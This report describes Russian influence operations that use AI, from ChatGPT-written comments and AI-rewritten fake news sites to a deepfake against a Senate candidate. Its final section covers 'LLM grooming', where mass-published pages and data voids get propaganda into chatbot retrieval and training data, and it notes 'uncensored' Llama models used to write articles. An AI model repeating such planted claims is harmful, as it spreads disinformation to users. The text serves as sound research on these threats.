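# Russian influence operations that use AI: Doppelganger, Bad Grammar and LLM grooming

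## How Doppelganger and Bad Grammar used ChatGPT

An influence operation is an attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Russian operators use generative AI to produce propaganda, from one-line comments to fake videos. They also publish material in bulk, apparently so that AI chatbots will repeat it. Much of what outsiders know about their use of AI to produce propaganda dates from May 2024, when OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced that it had banned the accounts of two Russian networks. Researchers had known about one of them, Doppelganger, since 2022. The other was new, and OpenAI named it Bad Grammar.

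Western governments hold the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow PR firm under Ilya Gambashidze, responsible for Doppelganger. The US, the UK and the EU have sanctioned the firm, and in May 2026 the UK also sanctioned 49 people who work there. An FBI agent testified in a 2024 affidavit that the firm was under the "direction and control" of the Russian presidential administration. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes internal chats in which "Sofia" oversees funding and demands explanations from Gambashidze. A spreadsheet in the same leak identifies her as Sofia Zakharova, a senior official in the administration. The plans in the leaked files include AI projects for 2026, but many of the files have no clear author, so some of the plans may have come from the officials rather than the firm.

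Doppelganger did not need AI. Its operators built websites that imitated real European news outlets and filled them with invented stories. One story, styled as a report in the German newspaper *Bild*, claimed that Ukrainian refugees had burned down their German hosts' home while trying to set fire to a Russian flag, according to a 2024 investigation by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty republished by FinChannel. To attract readers, the operators used throwaway accounts on X, most of which posted only once or twice. Each post linked to a random-looking address (one seemed to sell solar panels) that redirected to a Doppelganger site. The site opened only for visitors with an IP address in the target country, which hindered investigators elsewhere.

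OpenAI rates how far an operation has spread using the Breakout Scale, which comes from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and runs from 1 to 6. A Category 1 operation posts on a single platform and gets little amplification from outside its own network. A Category 2 operation posts on several platforms but still has no real audience. In Category 3, there are signs that genuine users have taken up the material, and in Category 4 it has reached mainstream media. Because the scale measures spread, an operation can reach a higher category without changing anyone's mind.

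### Bad Grammar: invented Americans on Telegram

Bad Grammar was a system for spamming comment sections on the messaging app Telegram. According to OpenAI's *Bad Grammar* (2024), the operators first used OpenAI's models to debug code, apparently for posting on Telegram automatically. They then generated Russian and English replies to particular Telegram posts and published them from what appear to have been at least a dozen accounts. OpenAI traced the activity to individuals from Russia but did not tie them to any company or agency.

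The operators asked ChatGPT to write English comments in the voices of invented Americans from different demographic groups and both political camps. Their prompts for Russian comments usually gave a theme but no speaker. The themes were the war in Ukraine, politics in Moldova and the Baltic states, and politics in the United States. A typical comment in Russian accused the presidents of Ukraine and Moldova of corruption and of selling out their people to the West. The English comments discussed immigration, economic hardship or the news of the day, and often concluded that America should stop supporting Ukraine. After the terrorist attack in Moscow on 22 March 2024, for which the authorities detained four Tajik nationals, the network created a new group of accounts that called for unity between Tajiks and Russians.

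Sometimes two of the invented people commented on the same post and contradicted each other, as had happened in earlier Russian operations. OpenAI suggested that the aim may have been to attract particular audiences or to promote division, but the comments alone don't show which.

The network chose strange channels to comment on. In a sample from February 2024, it tried to reply to three Telegram channels twice as often as to the next ten combined. It most often targeted Slavyangrad, a pro-Russian channel whose readers presumably needed little persuading. Some of the network's fake American accounts argued under posts from another of the three, which posed as a conservative American veteran but which Meta, the owner of Facebook, had already traced to Iran.

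Very few of the network's comments drew a like or a reply. They were a minority under most posts, so they did not crowd out other views. On a few occasions, the operators used the models to write what appear to be private messages, and the texts suggest that the recipient was a cryptocurrency scammer. OpenAI put the operation in Category 1, the lowest on the scale.

The name Bad Grammar refers partly to the ungrammatical English that the operation's accounts kept posting. Such errors are unexpected from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which learns from text and generates it. Perhaps the operators wrote some of the comments themselves.

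### Doppelganger: four teams and their output

Doppelganger was a larger operation than Bad Grammar. OpenAI found four clusters of accounts that behaved differently from one another, and judged them to be separate teams within the operation. OpenAI's *Operation "Doppelganger"* (2024) describes what each cluster did.

One team used OpenAI's models to generate short comments in English, French, German, Italian and Polish for X and for 9GAG, a meme-sharing site. The memes and videos posted with the comments apparently were not AI-generated, and some of the memes were years old. Because OpenAI does not serve Russia, the team reached the models through an intermediary that was in the business of getting around this restriction and had links to companies in Russia and the Czech Republic. OpenAI cut off the intermediary's access.

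A second cluster translated articles that seem to have been written originally in Russian into English and French. Many of the translations appeared on RRN, a site that researchers have repeatedly attributed to Doppelganger. The cluster also generated comments to promote the articles. Another cluster generated and corrected French articles for a different Doppelganger site. The last cluster worked in German, using the models to condense articles from a Doppelganger site called Grenzezank into posts for a Facebook page and group of the same name.

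Most of this was familiar office work, done faster. The translators started from existing Russian articles, and the German team reused material that was already online. The agency also kept employing people. Laine and colleagues report that the 49 people the UK sanctioned two years later included writers, translators and video makers.

The operators sometimes asked for cartoons of prominent European politicians and critics of Russia, and the models refused. The models also refused requests from other operations banned that spring. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) covers five operations (the other three came from China, Iran and an Israeli company), and notes that some of the operators had published the models' refusal messages on social media and their own websites. A refusal evidently hinders an operator, but only slightly when old memes from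 the internet will do instead.

On 9GAG the accounts mostly had pictures of celebrities or cats, and they posted in channels about pets, sport, humour and dating. After each post, three to five other accounts replied with "hahaha" or "lol". Those accounts engaged only with the campaign's own posts, and most of them were created on the same day. Other users noticed and called them bots. One post in the "Motor Vehicles" channel, which combined a generated comment about Ukraine with a video about Gaza, got 11 upvotes and 93 downvotes. Posts typically got 5 to 10 upvotes, mainly from the campaign's own accounts, and 15 to 200 downvotes.

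On X, a typical post had around 1,000 shares but no likes or replies. Posts that real people share that often also get likes and replies, so OpenAI took this as a sign that fake accounts had done the sharing. One post did get three replies, all calling it a fake. The operators also made technical mistakes, such as making some of their English, German and Polish articles available only to visitors in France.

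OpenAI rated this activity Category 2. The like and reply counts come from public posts and reliably measure how users reacted, but they measure readership less reliably. The posts on X were meant to get people to click a link, and likes and replies do not show how many did.

OpenAI concluded that AI had let the operators of all five operations produce more text, with fewer language errors, than they could have managed alone, but had not meaningfully enlarged their audience. Both conclusions are plausible. Doppelganger already had plenty of material. In a video among the leaked files that FinChannel describes, Gambashidze's team claims 39,899 pieces of content for January to April 2024, and an internal document credits a bot network with nearly 34 million comments in the same months. These are the agency's own figures, which it had good reason to inflate, and how much of the output passed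 through ChatGPT is unknown. But if the operation could produce comments on anywhere near that scale, its problem was a lack of readers, and producing more text would not solve it.

### What changed in the later bans

Later Russian operators put more effort into finding credible places to publish their text. Stop News, apparently run by a Russian marketing company, filled sham news sites for Africa and Britain with AI-generated articles and cartoonish images. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) puts it in Category 3, mainly because a school in Wales, a church in Yorkshire and other organisations carried notices of "information partnerships" with the sites.

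A year later the operators returned and used ChatGPT to write scripts for short news videos and prompts for other companies' video generators. One of their TikTok channels had an AI-generated newsreader and about 1,900 followers. In *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), OpenAI also lowered the earlier rating to Category 2, because VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers had found that the partnerships were probably fictional. They had also found that the operators used technical flaws to plant the notices on the partners' websites.

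In February 2026 OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Their users generated posts for Rybar's own channels and batches of comments for X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that one user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and six of the tweets appeared on six different accounts. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827. Since the tweets came from the same prompt, follower counts explain the difference in views better than the text does. OpenAI rated the operation at the top of Category 3.

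The same round of bans included an operator, probably in Russia, who wrote commentary on African politics. The commentary appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI could find no credible evidence that Godsin exists. The operator's Facebook pages did poorly, but the articles in real outlets were enough to place the operation at the low end of Category 4.

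The operators also created their own source of authority, the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as an "expert community" in Israel. Its website, which dates from February 2025, listed famous scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and published an index of national "sovereignty" that made Russia look good and Western countries look bad. At least three of the people listed were current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of the three had heard of the institute, according to the think tank's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

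ChatGPT played a modest part in this. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the operators wrote their prompts in Russian, connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian. They mainly wanted social media posts to promote the institute's articles on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. They also generated replies to real Substack writers, usually asking them to follow the institute's channel. One operator wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which attacked Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another used ChatGPT to create logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the US, France, Poland and Turkey.

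OpenAI's models did not write the articles on the website. OpenAI checked a sample of 36, published between September 2025 and May 2026, and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Some carried the wrong author. A piece on migration governance, taken from the Migration Policy Institute in Washington, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. Other texts look like machine translation from a Slavic language. An article on Germany refers to the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light, instead of the German term *Ampelkoalition*. Copying real scholarship had an advantage over generating articles, because experts had written it and it was good enough to pass as their work.

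It is unclear who ran the institute. Online traces suggest that a few real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences and in submissions to publications, but OpenAI could not determine what connection they had to the operators in Russia. Posts typically got few views and the institute's accounts had few subscribers, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category 3 and considered its infrastructure more important than the audience it had reached so far.

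Six weeks later OpenAI announced its first Category 5 rating, for an operation in Latin America that it called Dark Clark. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes the episode that led to that rating. By their own account, the operators posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, the wartime nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet repeated the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for Bandera's admirers. The operation also ran a research centre whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians, according to OpenAI findings reported in Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted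 Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

These ratings rise from 1 and 2 in 2024 to 5 in 2026, but they do not show that AI propaganda is becoming more effective. In 2024 OpenAI rated only the part of Doppelganger's activity that involved its models. In Dark Clark, NPR notes, the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors and less to generate fake material. The hoax that reached the European Parliament was an old-fashioned one, sent by email. The operators did use ChatGPT for forged leaks and audio scripts, some of which spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Even so, OpenAI said, in a passage that Antoniuk quotes, that the operation closely resembled those from before AI.

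### What OpenAI cannot see

All of these cases come from OpenAI's investigations of its own users. OpenAI can read their prompts, which outside researchers cannot, and search the internet for matching text, but it often cannot trace how the content spread. It acknowledged in 2024 that it does not always know how the content is distributed, and in the Rybar case it could not establish how the comments got from ChatGPT to the accounts that posted them. Some of its investigations also began with outside information. Meta's reporting led it to Stop News, and a lead from Meta led it to the person who wrote the Godsin articles, so OpenAI may well miss operators that nobody else has noticed.

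OpenAI also rates the impact of operations that used its own products, and it has an interest in that impact being small. There is no sign that it has skewed the ratings. The only rating that outsiders are known to have corrected, for Stop News, was too high. VIGINUM's research found that mistake, but most of the other ratings have had no comparable check. Operators' own reports can't replace outside checks. The people behind Dark Clark, for example, claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with.

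Russian operations have also used AI tools other than ChatGPT. The Stop News operators made their videos with tools that OpenAI could not identify, and whoever wrote the Godsin articles also tried Google's Gemini. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the research group INPACT found invoices showing that Politology, a successor to the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence network, had paid for both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can check their own logs for such use, but nobody can do this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer.

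In the clearest example, a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to polish a status report that was plainly about the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports mentioned running the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen locally. OpenAI learned this only because the user wanted help with the reports. Dark Clark's operators exposed themselves in much the same way. A Russian team that ran its own model and wrote its own reports would not appear in OpenAI's records.

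## AI-generated articles and videos in election campaigns

At least one Russian operation, which researchers call Storm-1516, runs its own AI models. It specialises in invented scandals about politicians, which it spreads through staged or AI-generated videos and fake news sites. Many of the sites belong to a network called CopyCop. The security company Recorded Future uses the two names interchangeably, whereas the EU treats CopyCop as a set of websites that supports Storm-1516. The EU's usage is clearer because the operation spreads some of its fakes without using a website.

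A typical fake begins with an accusation that would ruin a politician if it were true, such as sexual abuse or secretly owning a villa. To provide a witness, the operators can stage an interview, generate a person with AI, or put photographs of real people into a sham newscast. Next, a site that looks like a local newspaper reports the accusation, which gives people an article to link to. Pro-Russian influencers and paid accounts then spread the story on social media, and other Russian networks copy it.

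The operators use AI to make some of the videos and to fill the websites. A news site whose only article accused a candidate of crimes would look odd, so they surround that article with ordinary news that a language model rewrites from real outlets. People seem to write the accusations. In mid-2024 Recorded Future judged that people had probably written the targeted stories on CopyCop's newest sites, and found that the AI-written articles got little or no amplification on social media. The operators also rely largely on people, some of them paid, to spread the stories.

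### The video against James Talarico

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted two videos of a man who said that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, had sexually assaulted him in 2012. Talarico had taught at a middle school in San Antonio from 2011 to 2013, and the account used the name of one of his real pupils. The accusation was false. In a phone interview the next day for Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), the former pupil said that the man in the video was not him, that it was "very bad AI", and that Talarico had been a great teacher who never did anything of the kind. He guessed that somebody had used pictures from his Facebook page.

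The fake was carefully researched, with a name, school and year that fitted Talarico's career, but it was crudely made. The man's lips did not quite match the audio, his body and the background hardly moved, and his voice was monotonous. A detection tool rated the videos 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. Such tools can be wrong, but Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, also judged that AI had probably generated the video. The pupil's denial is enough to show that it was fake, however it was made.

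The social network analysis company Graphika and other researchers attributed the video to Storm-1516, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Darren Linvill, a media forensics expert at Clemson University, agreed because accounts sharing the new material had shared earlier Storm-1516 material, and the videos resembled the operation's previous ones. The evidence is good for who spread the video but somewhat weaker for who made it, and Linvill called the link likely rather than certain. The Russian embassy in Washington did not respond to questions about the video and has previously denied interfering in American elections.

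X suspended the account, but the video had already drawn more than 850,000 views in its first day. *Covert Russian election interference group targets James Talarico with disinformation campaign* (Koithan, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the Talarico fakes had close to a million views in total by 22 October. A week after the first post, copies were still online, some with hundreds of shares.

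Storm-1516 probably also made a video against Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio. It imitated a newscast and showed pictures of his former staff, including Haya Akbik, a former intern. She called the claims attributed to her "completely made up", according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). Farid found likely AI manipulation in this video too but described it as a "fairly low-tech fake". The operators evidently don't always need a convincing artificial person and can sometimes use a real name and photograph instead.

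The morning after the Talarico video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overview, the summary shown above search results, repeated the false claim. The pages that AI Overview cited did not mention the accusation. The video did accuse him, so in a narrow sense somebody had, but a useful answer would have added that the accusation came from an anonymous account and that nobody had confirmed it.

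The video was only a day old, so the models can hardly have learned the claim from their training data, the text a model learns from before its release. They almost certainly found it through retrieval, in which a chatbot searches the web when a user asks a question. The claim fell into a data void, a topic with so few reliable sources that unreliable ones dominate the search results. Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News on the same day and found no report of the claim from an established outlet. Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards in September for the midterm elections, and Microsoft had warned that election information "changes quickly" and may be incomplete.

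In the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, Jessica Brandt argues that chatbots made the claim seem more authoritative by presenting it as an answer, and helped it reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. The first point is plausible, but the second is hard to assess because nobody outside Google and Microsoft knows how many people asked about Talarico before the answers changed. Someone who had never heard the rumour would have had little reason to ask. Brandt also says it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or merely benefited from them.

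The operation had tried almost the same thing in 2024, two years earlier, when it spread a false accusation of sexual abuse against Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota and Kamala Harris's running mate. Walz, like Talarico, is a former teacher. Both fakes appeared late in a campaign, when a candidate has little time to answer. The cases differ most clearly in who exposed the makers. Companies and academics traced the Talarico video, and the US cybersecurity agency that had publicly identified Russian videos in earlier elections did not respond to questions about it. In 2024 the US government itself imposed sanctions, which it announced on 31 December. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia* accuses a Moscow organisation of manipulating a video to make baseless accusations about a vice-presidential candidate. The release does not name the candidate, but the description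 fits Walz. It also does not explain how the video was manipulated, so it is weak evidence that AI generated the witness.

### John Mark Dougan and CopyCop

The Center for Geopolitical Expertise is a Moscow organisation founded by the Russian nationalist thinker Aleksandr Dugin. According to the US Treasury, its staff work directly with a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, that oversees sabotage, political interference and cyberwarfare. The centre built its own server for generative AI tools because foreign hosting companies would have blocked its work. The GRU gave money to the centre and a network of helpers in the US to run the server and at least 100 fake news sites. It also paid part of the rent for the apartment that housed the server.

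The Treasury named the centre's director, Valery Korovin, but not John Mark Dougan, whom researchers consider the operator of the sites. A year later, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025) imposed sanctions on Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida who fled to Russia in 2016. It describes him cautiously as "publicly accused" of operating CopyCop and supporting Storm-1516, and cites reports from Western authorities and independent investigators that link him to the GRU and the centre.

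When the New York Times wrote about a group of sites that imitated defunct American newspapers, Dougan replied that he was a US citizen and owned them, but denied that they belonged to a Russian influence operation (Recorded Future, 2024). The remaining dispute is over who backs him. The sanctions documents give the governments' conclusions but omit most of the evidence. Recorded Future also considers it very likely that he runs CopyCop with support from the centre and the GRU.

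The network grows in bursts. Its operators registered 120 sites in three days in May 2024, ahead of the American election, and by then it had more than 1,000 invented author profiles. They set up over 300 more sites in the first nine months of 2025, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). At least 141 of these posed as French media. Others belonged to an invented fact-checking organisation called Truefact, which published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, languages the network had not used before. With a language model, the operators can publish in Swahili without hiring anyone who speaks it.

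The number of sites is a poor measure of their reach, because most sit idle or republish rewritten news until the operators need one for a particular story. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried one of the network's own fabrications or been mentioned on social media, while the other 29 were publishing other people's news.

A CopyCop site used OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2023, but by 2025 the network was running models itself. By then, Recorded Future had identified two versions of Meta's Llama 3 that the network was probably using to write articles. Both were "uncensored", meaning somebody had altered them so that they no longer refused requests. The models are old and, at 8 billion parameters, small by 2026 standards, but rewriting a news article is an easy task.

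Germany's federal election of February 2025 is the best-documented European case. Recorded Future found 94 CopyCop sites aimed at it. Like the rest of the network, they published AI-written articles in bulk and could also carry targeted fakes. One CopyCop site, the Toronto Journal, posed as a Canadian newspaper and carried invented material about Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor after the election. Ahead of Armenia's parliamentary election in June 2026, CopyCop also set up a site that impersonated the country's Green Party.

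### DC Weekly before and after it adopted AI

The best evidence of what AI does for such an operation comes from DC Weekly, one of Dougan's reported sites. It posed as an American news outlet, with fictional journalists and a constant supply of new articles. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a nearly complete record of its posts before the BBC exposed it in December 2023, and analyses the 22,889 articles that appeared between April and November of that year.

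The site switched to AI on or about 20 September 2023, which allowed the researchers to compare its articles from before and after. Until then it had copied articles word for word, mainly from The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and the Russian state outlet RT. Sometimes it replaced the original outlet's name with its own. After the switch, the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere. The operators forgot to remove some of the model's notes. A note in one article read that GPT-3 had generated it and that it did not necessarily reflect the views of Fox News. Other notes revealed instructions to be cynical about NATO and the US government, or to favour Republicans and Donald Trump. The operators also had the model score articles for importance, presumably to decide which ones to use.

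After DC Weekly adopted AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The researchers based this comparison on a busier period that ended two months before the switch, because the site had then slowed down and including those two months would have made the increase look even larger. They can't rule out that something else changed at the same time, such as an increase in money or staff, which would also produce more articles.

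The evidence that DC Weekly covered a wider range of topics is mixed. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate what share of each article belonged to each of 28 topics. From these shares, p₁ to p₂₈, they calculated the article's entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero if the article has a single topic and rises as it mixes more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and the later period scored higher whatever number of topics they chose between 4 and 48. This average measures how much individual articles mix topics, so a site that published one article only on guns, one only on football and one only on taxes would score zero. The change of sources is better evidence of a wider range. Once a model could add the desired slant, DC Weekly was no longer limited to outlets that already had it, and began to take articles from Fox News and to translate Russian state media.

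A second test compared June with October 2023. The researchers used a language model to score, from 0 to 1, the confidence that each article mentioned a subject. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, but fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for American domestic news. The increases remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. Without that control, Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October might have explained the rise for guns. It is unclear whether the operators wanted more crime stories or got them by accident.

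The researchers then tested whether the AI-written articles persuaded people. They randomly chose ten articles about the invasion of Ukraine from each period and showed American adults articles from one period or the other. The sample was balanced by age, gender and politics, and the final analysis covered 880 people, who rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the site. The measure of agreement came from *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), which had found that GPT-3 could write highly persuasive propaganda and that, with human editing, its articles were sometimes as persuasive as the foreign propagandists' originals. In the DC Weekly survey, articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The older, copied articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically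 significant. Participants also rated the site about equally credible in both periods.

AI let DC Weekly publish more articles without noticeably changing how persuasive they were. The articles it replaced had cost the operators almost nothing, since they were stolen. The survey also paid people to read the articles, whereas a fake newspaper has to attract readers. Wack and colleagues suggest that the bulk articles served mainly as a backdrop for the site's invented stories, which did attract readers. One of these stories claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

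### Views and votes

The largest claims of success come from the Russian side. Bloomberg's investigation *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked files in which the Social Design Agency, the Moscow firm behind Doppelganger, assessed hoaxes that Bloomberg attributes to Storm-1516. The agency counted 86 million views, 10 million of them from posts by 19 "project contractors", for a hoax claiming that Zelensky had bought his mother two apartments in the Burj Khalifa in Dubai. It counted 10.6 million views, including 2 million from 17 contractors, for another claiming that Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had bought a villa in France.

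If these figures are right, the contractors' own posts produced about 12% of the views in the first case and 19% in the second. The rest could have come from people who believed the story, but also from bots, other paid accounts or users mocking it. The agency had reason to count views generously, because a case study with a high count can help it win the next contract. The individual contractors have a similar incentive, because views are the evidence that they did their job. The figures need an independent check before they can count as evidence of success, though none of this proves that anyone falsified them.

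Even an accurate view count would not measure the Talarico video's effect on the election. A view means that a post appeared on a screen. The same person can produce several views, and many of the people who saw the video presumably lived outside Texas. To change the result, the video had to reach Texas voters who had not yet voted and would otherwise have chosen Talarico, and convince enough of them to stay at home or vote for someone else. The people most likely to believe it may have been those who already disliked him and would not have voted for him anyway.

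Talarico won, becoming the first Democrat elected to represent Texas in the Senate since 1988 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). Pashinyan won decisively in June 2026. The fakes did not defeat either man, but both might have won by more without them. Similarly, Harris and Walz's defeat in 2024 is not evidence that the accusation against Walz worked, because they might have lost anyway. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare voters who saw a fake with similar voters who did not.

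Some smaller effects are easier to establish. The Talarico fake led chatbots to give false answers, and the two Senate videos attached real people's names to accusations they had never made. According to a leaked chat, the villa story forced Pashinyan to deny it, which would have taken some of his time and given the story more publicity.

In official documents, the US Treasury describes an attempt to influence the American electorate in 2024, and the EU accuses Dougan of helping to undermine democracy, but neither says that a fake changed an election result. They did not have to show that, because the sanctions punish taking part in such operations, whether or not they succeed.

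## How the Pravda network and Project 2026 try to reach chatbots

The chatbots that repeated the accusation against James Talarico almost certainly found it by searching the web. A web page can also influence a chatbot much earlier, if a developer collects the page as training data. A propagandist might therefore publish a claim on thousands of pages, hoping that language models will learn or retrieve it and then repeat it. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, named this technique LLM grooming in February 2025. The term covers only deliberate attempts, not cases where a chatbot picks up propaganda by accident.

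### Two routes from a web page to an answer

In January 2023 the Russian state outlet RT published an article promoting a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers use for training data, saved the article at least 17 times that year. Researchers at DFRLab, part of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, later gave the article's opening sentence to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model trained on text up to December 2023, and the model produced the rest almost word for word. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* treats this as a sign that the article was in the training data. The match is hard to explain otherwise, though Meta may have got the text from a source other than Common Crawl.

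Several things could have stopped the article on its way to a chatbot. Sometimes the archive never gets the text. Many pages from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, show their articles only after a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's software does not run scripts, so it saved empty pages. Developers also remove unwanted sites and duplicates from the archive, and score the remaining pages for quality. Even if a claim gets through, other material the model learns about the subject may outweigh it. A base model only continues text, and the further training that turns it into a chatbot can teach it to reject the claim.

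Retrieval is much faster. In early 2025 NewsGuard asked ten chatbots why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, although he had not banned it and the app had never been available in Ukraine. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes a chatbot that said Zelensky had banned the app because of posts critical of him, and cited three articles from a Pravda site devoted to Trump.

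A chatbot produces such an answer by turning the question into search terms, then selecting and summarising some of the pages the search returns. A lower search ranking or a list of blocked sources might have kept the Pravda articles out of the answer. Even with the articles included, the model could have detected that no reliable source confirmed the ban, but this was harder because the question was worded as if the ban had happened.

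Reliable outlets rarely report that something has not happened, so the only pages about an invented event may come from the people who invented it. This leaves a data void like the one around the Talarico accusation. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) gives the example of a January 2025 report in Russian state media that Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 instructor, had been killed in Ukraine. The Danish military said it had several employees of that name but no such instructor. Before the report, the only Jepp Hansen mentioned online was an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to America, so the Russian story had no competition. Russian denials of the massacre in Bucha, by contrast, have to compete with extensive reporting in many languages.

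In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested such gaps by publishing one page on each of a set of poorly covered topics and then asking three chatbots about them. A single page could be enough to get into an answer, and wording the question sceptically helped only slightly. The questions used the same key terms as the pages, as if somebody had already told the user what to look up, so the experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary questions. Still, if one page can be enough, a propagandist gains little from the thousandth copy of the same claim and more from pages on many different subjects, because one of them may match an obscure question.

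People often confuse the two routes, retrieved data and training data. NewsGuard wrote in March 2025 that the Pravda network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", but much of the coverage referred to training data. Examples include the headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) and the summary in Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. NewsGuard added to the confusion by describing LLM grooming, later in the same article, as saturating training data.

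NewsGuard's own examples suggest that chatbots found Pravda articles through web searches rather than learning them in training. One chatbot cited an article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its results, which is far too recent to have been in the training data. The difference matters to developers because they can block a website from a chatbot's searches almost at once, but removing something a model has already learned is much harder.

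### The Pravda network

VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 and named it Portal Kombat. Its report, *Portal Kombat* (2024), describes 193 sites created in three periods. The oldest, created from 2013 onwards, mostly carried harmless local news for towns in Russia and Ukraine. After the full-scale invasion of 2022, the operators added 41 sites for Russian speakers in Ukrainian towns. In June 2023 they launched five sites for Western audiences, in French, German, Polish, Spanish and English, under the name Pravda (Russian for "truth").

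The sites publish nothing original. Software copies posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official bodies, translates them where necessary and publishes the result. The five Western sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months. Nobody seems to check the translations. The French site translated the name of Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, as "The Column", and other sites write BRICS as "BRIKS", following the Russian spelling.

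A more recent case shows how the copying makes a weak claim look well supported. In February 2026 Radio Prima, a local Belgian entertainment station, carried a short article about a phone call in which Zelensky supposedly told Belgium's prime minister that the situation at the front was "catastrophic". No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and it probably never took place. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) documents the story on nine Telegram channels and twenty Pravda sites on a single day. Someone searching for the call would have found what looked like twenty news sites reporting it, all relying on the same article.

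By then the network had more than 150 sites in over 80 languages. Counts vary because the operators keep moving sites to new addresses. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project found 182 addresses but only 97 distinct sites.

The often-quoted figure of 3.6 million articles a year comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The researchers chose ten of the 97 sites at random, counted what each published in 48 hours, and scaled up the average of 213.4 articles per site to the whole network and a full year. The sample was small and very uneven, with 1,112 of the 2,134 articles coming from the Serbian-language site and three from the site for Guinea-Bissau. It also missed some of the busiest sites, including the American one, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, so the researchers thought their estimate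 was too low.

NewsGuard's statement that the Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone looks too high. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* gives a direct count of more than 3.7 million, which is not limited to a single year, although it leaves out some of the Ukrainian sites.

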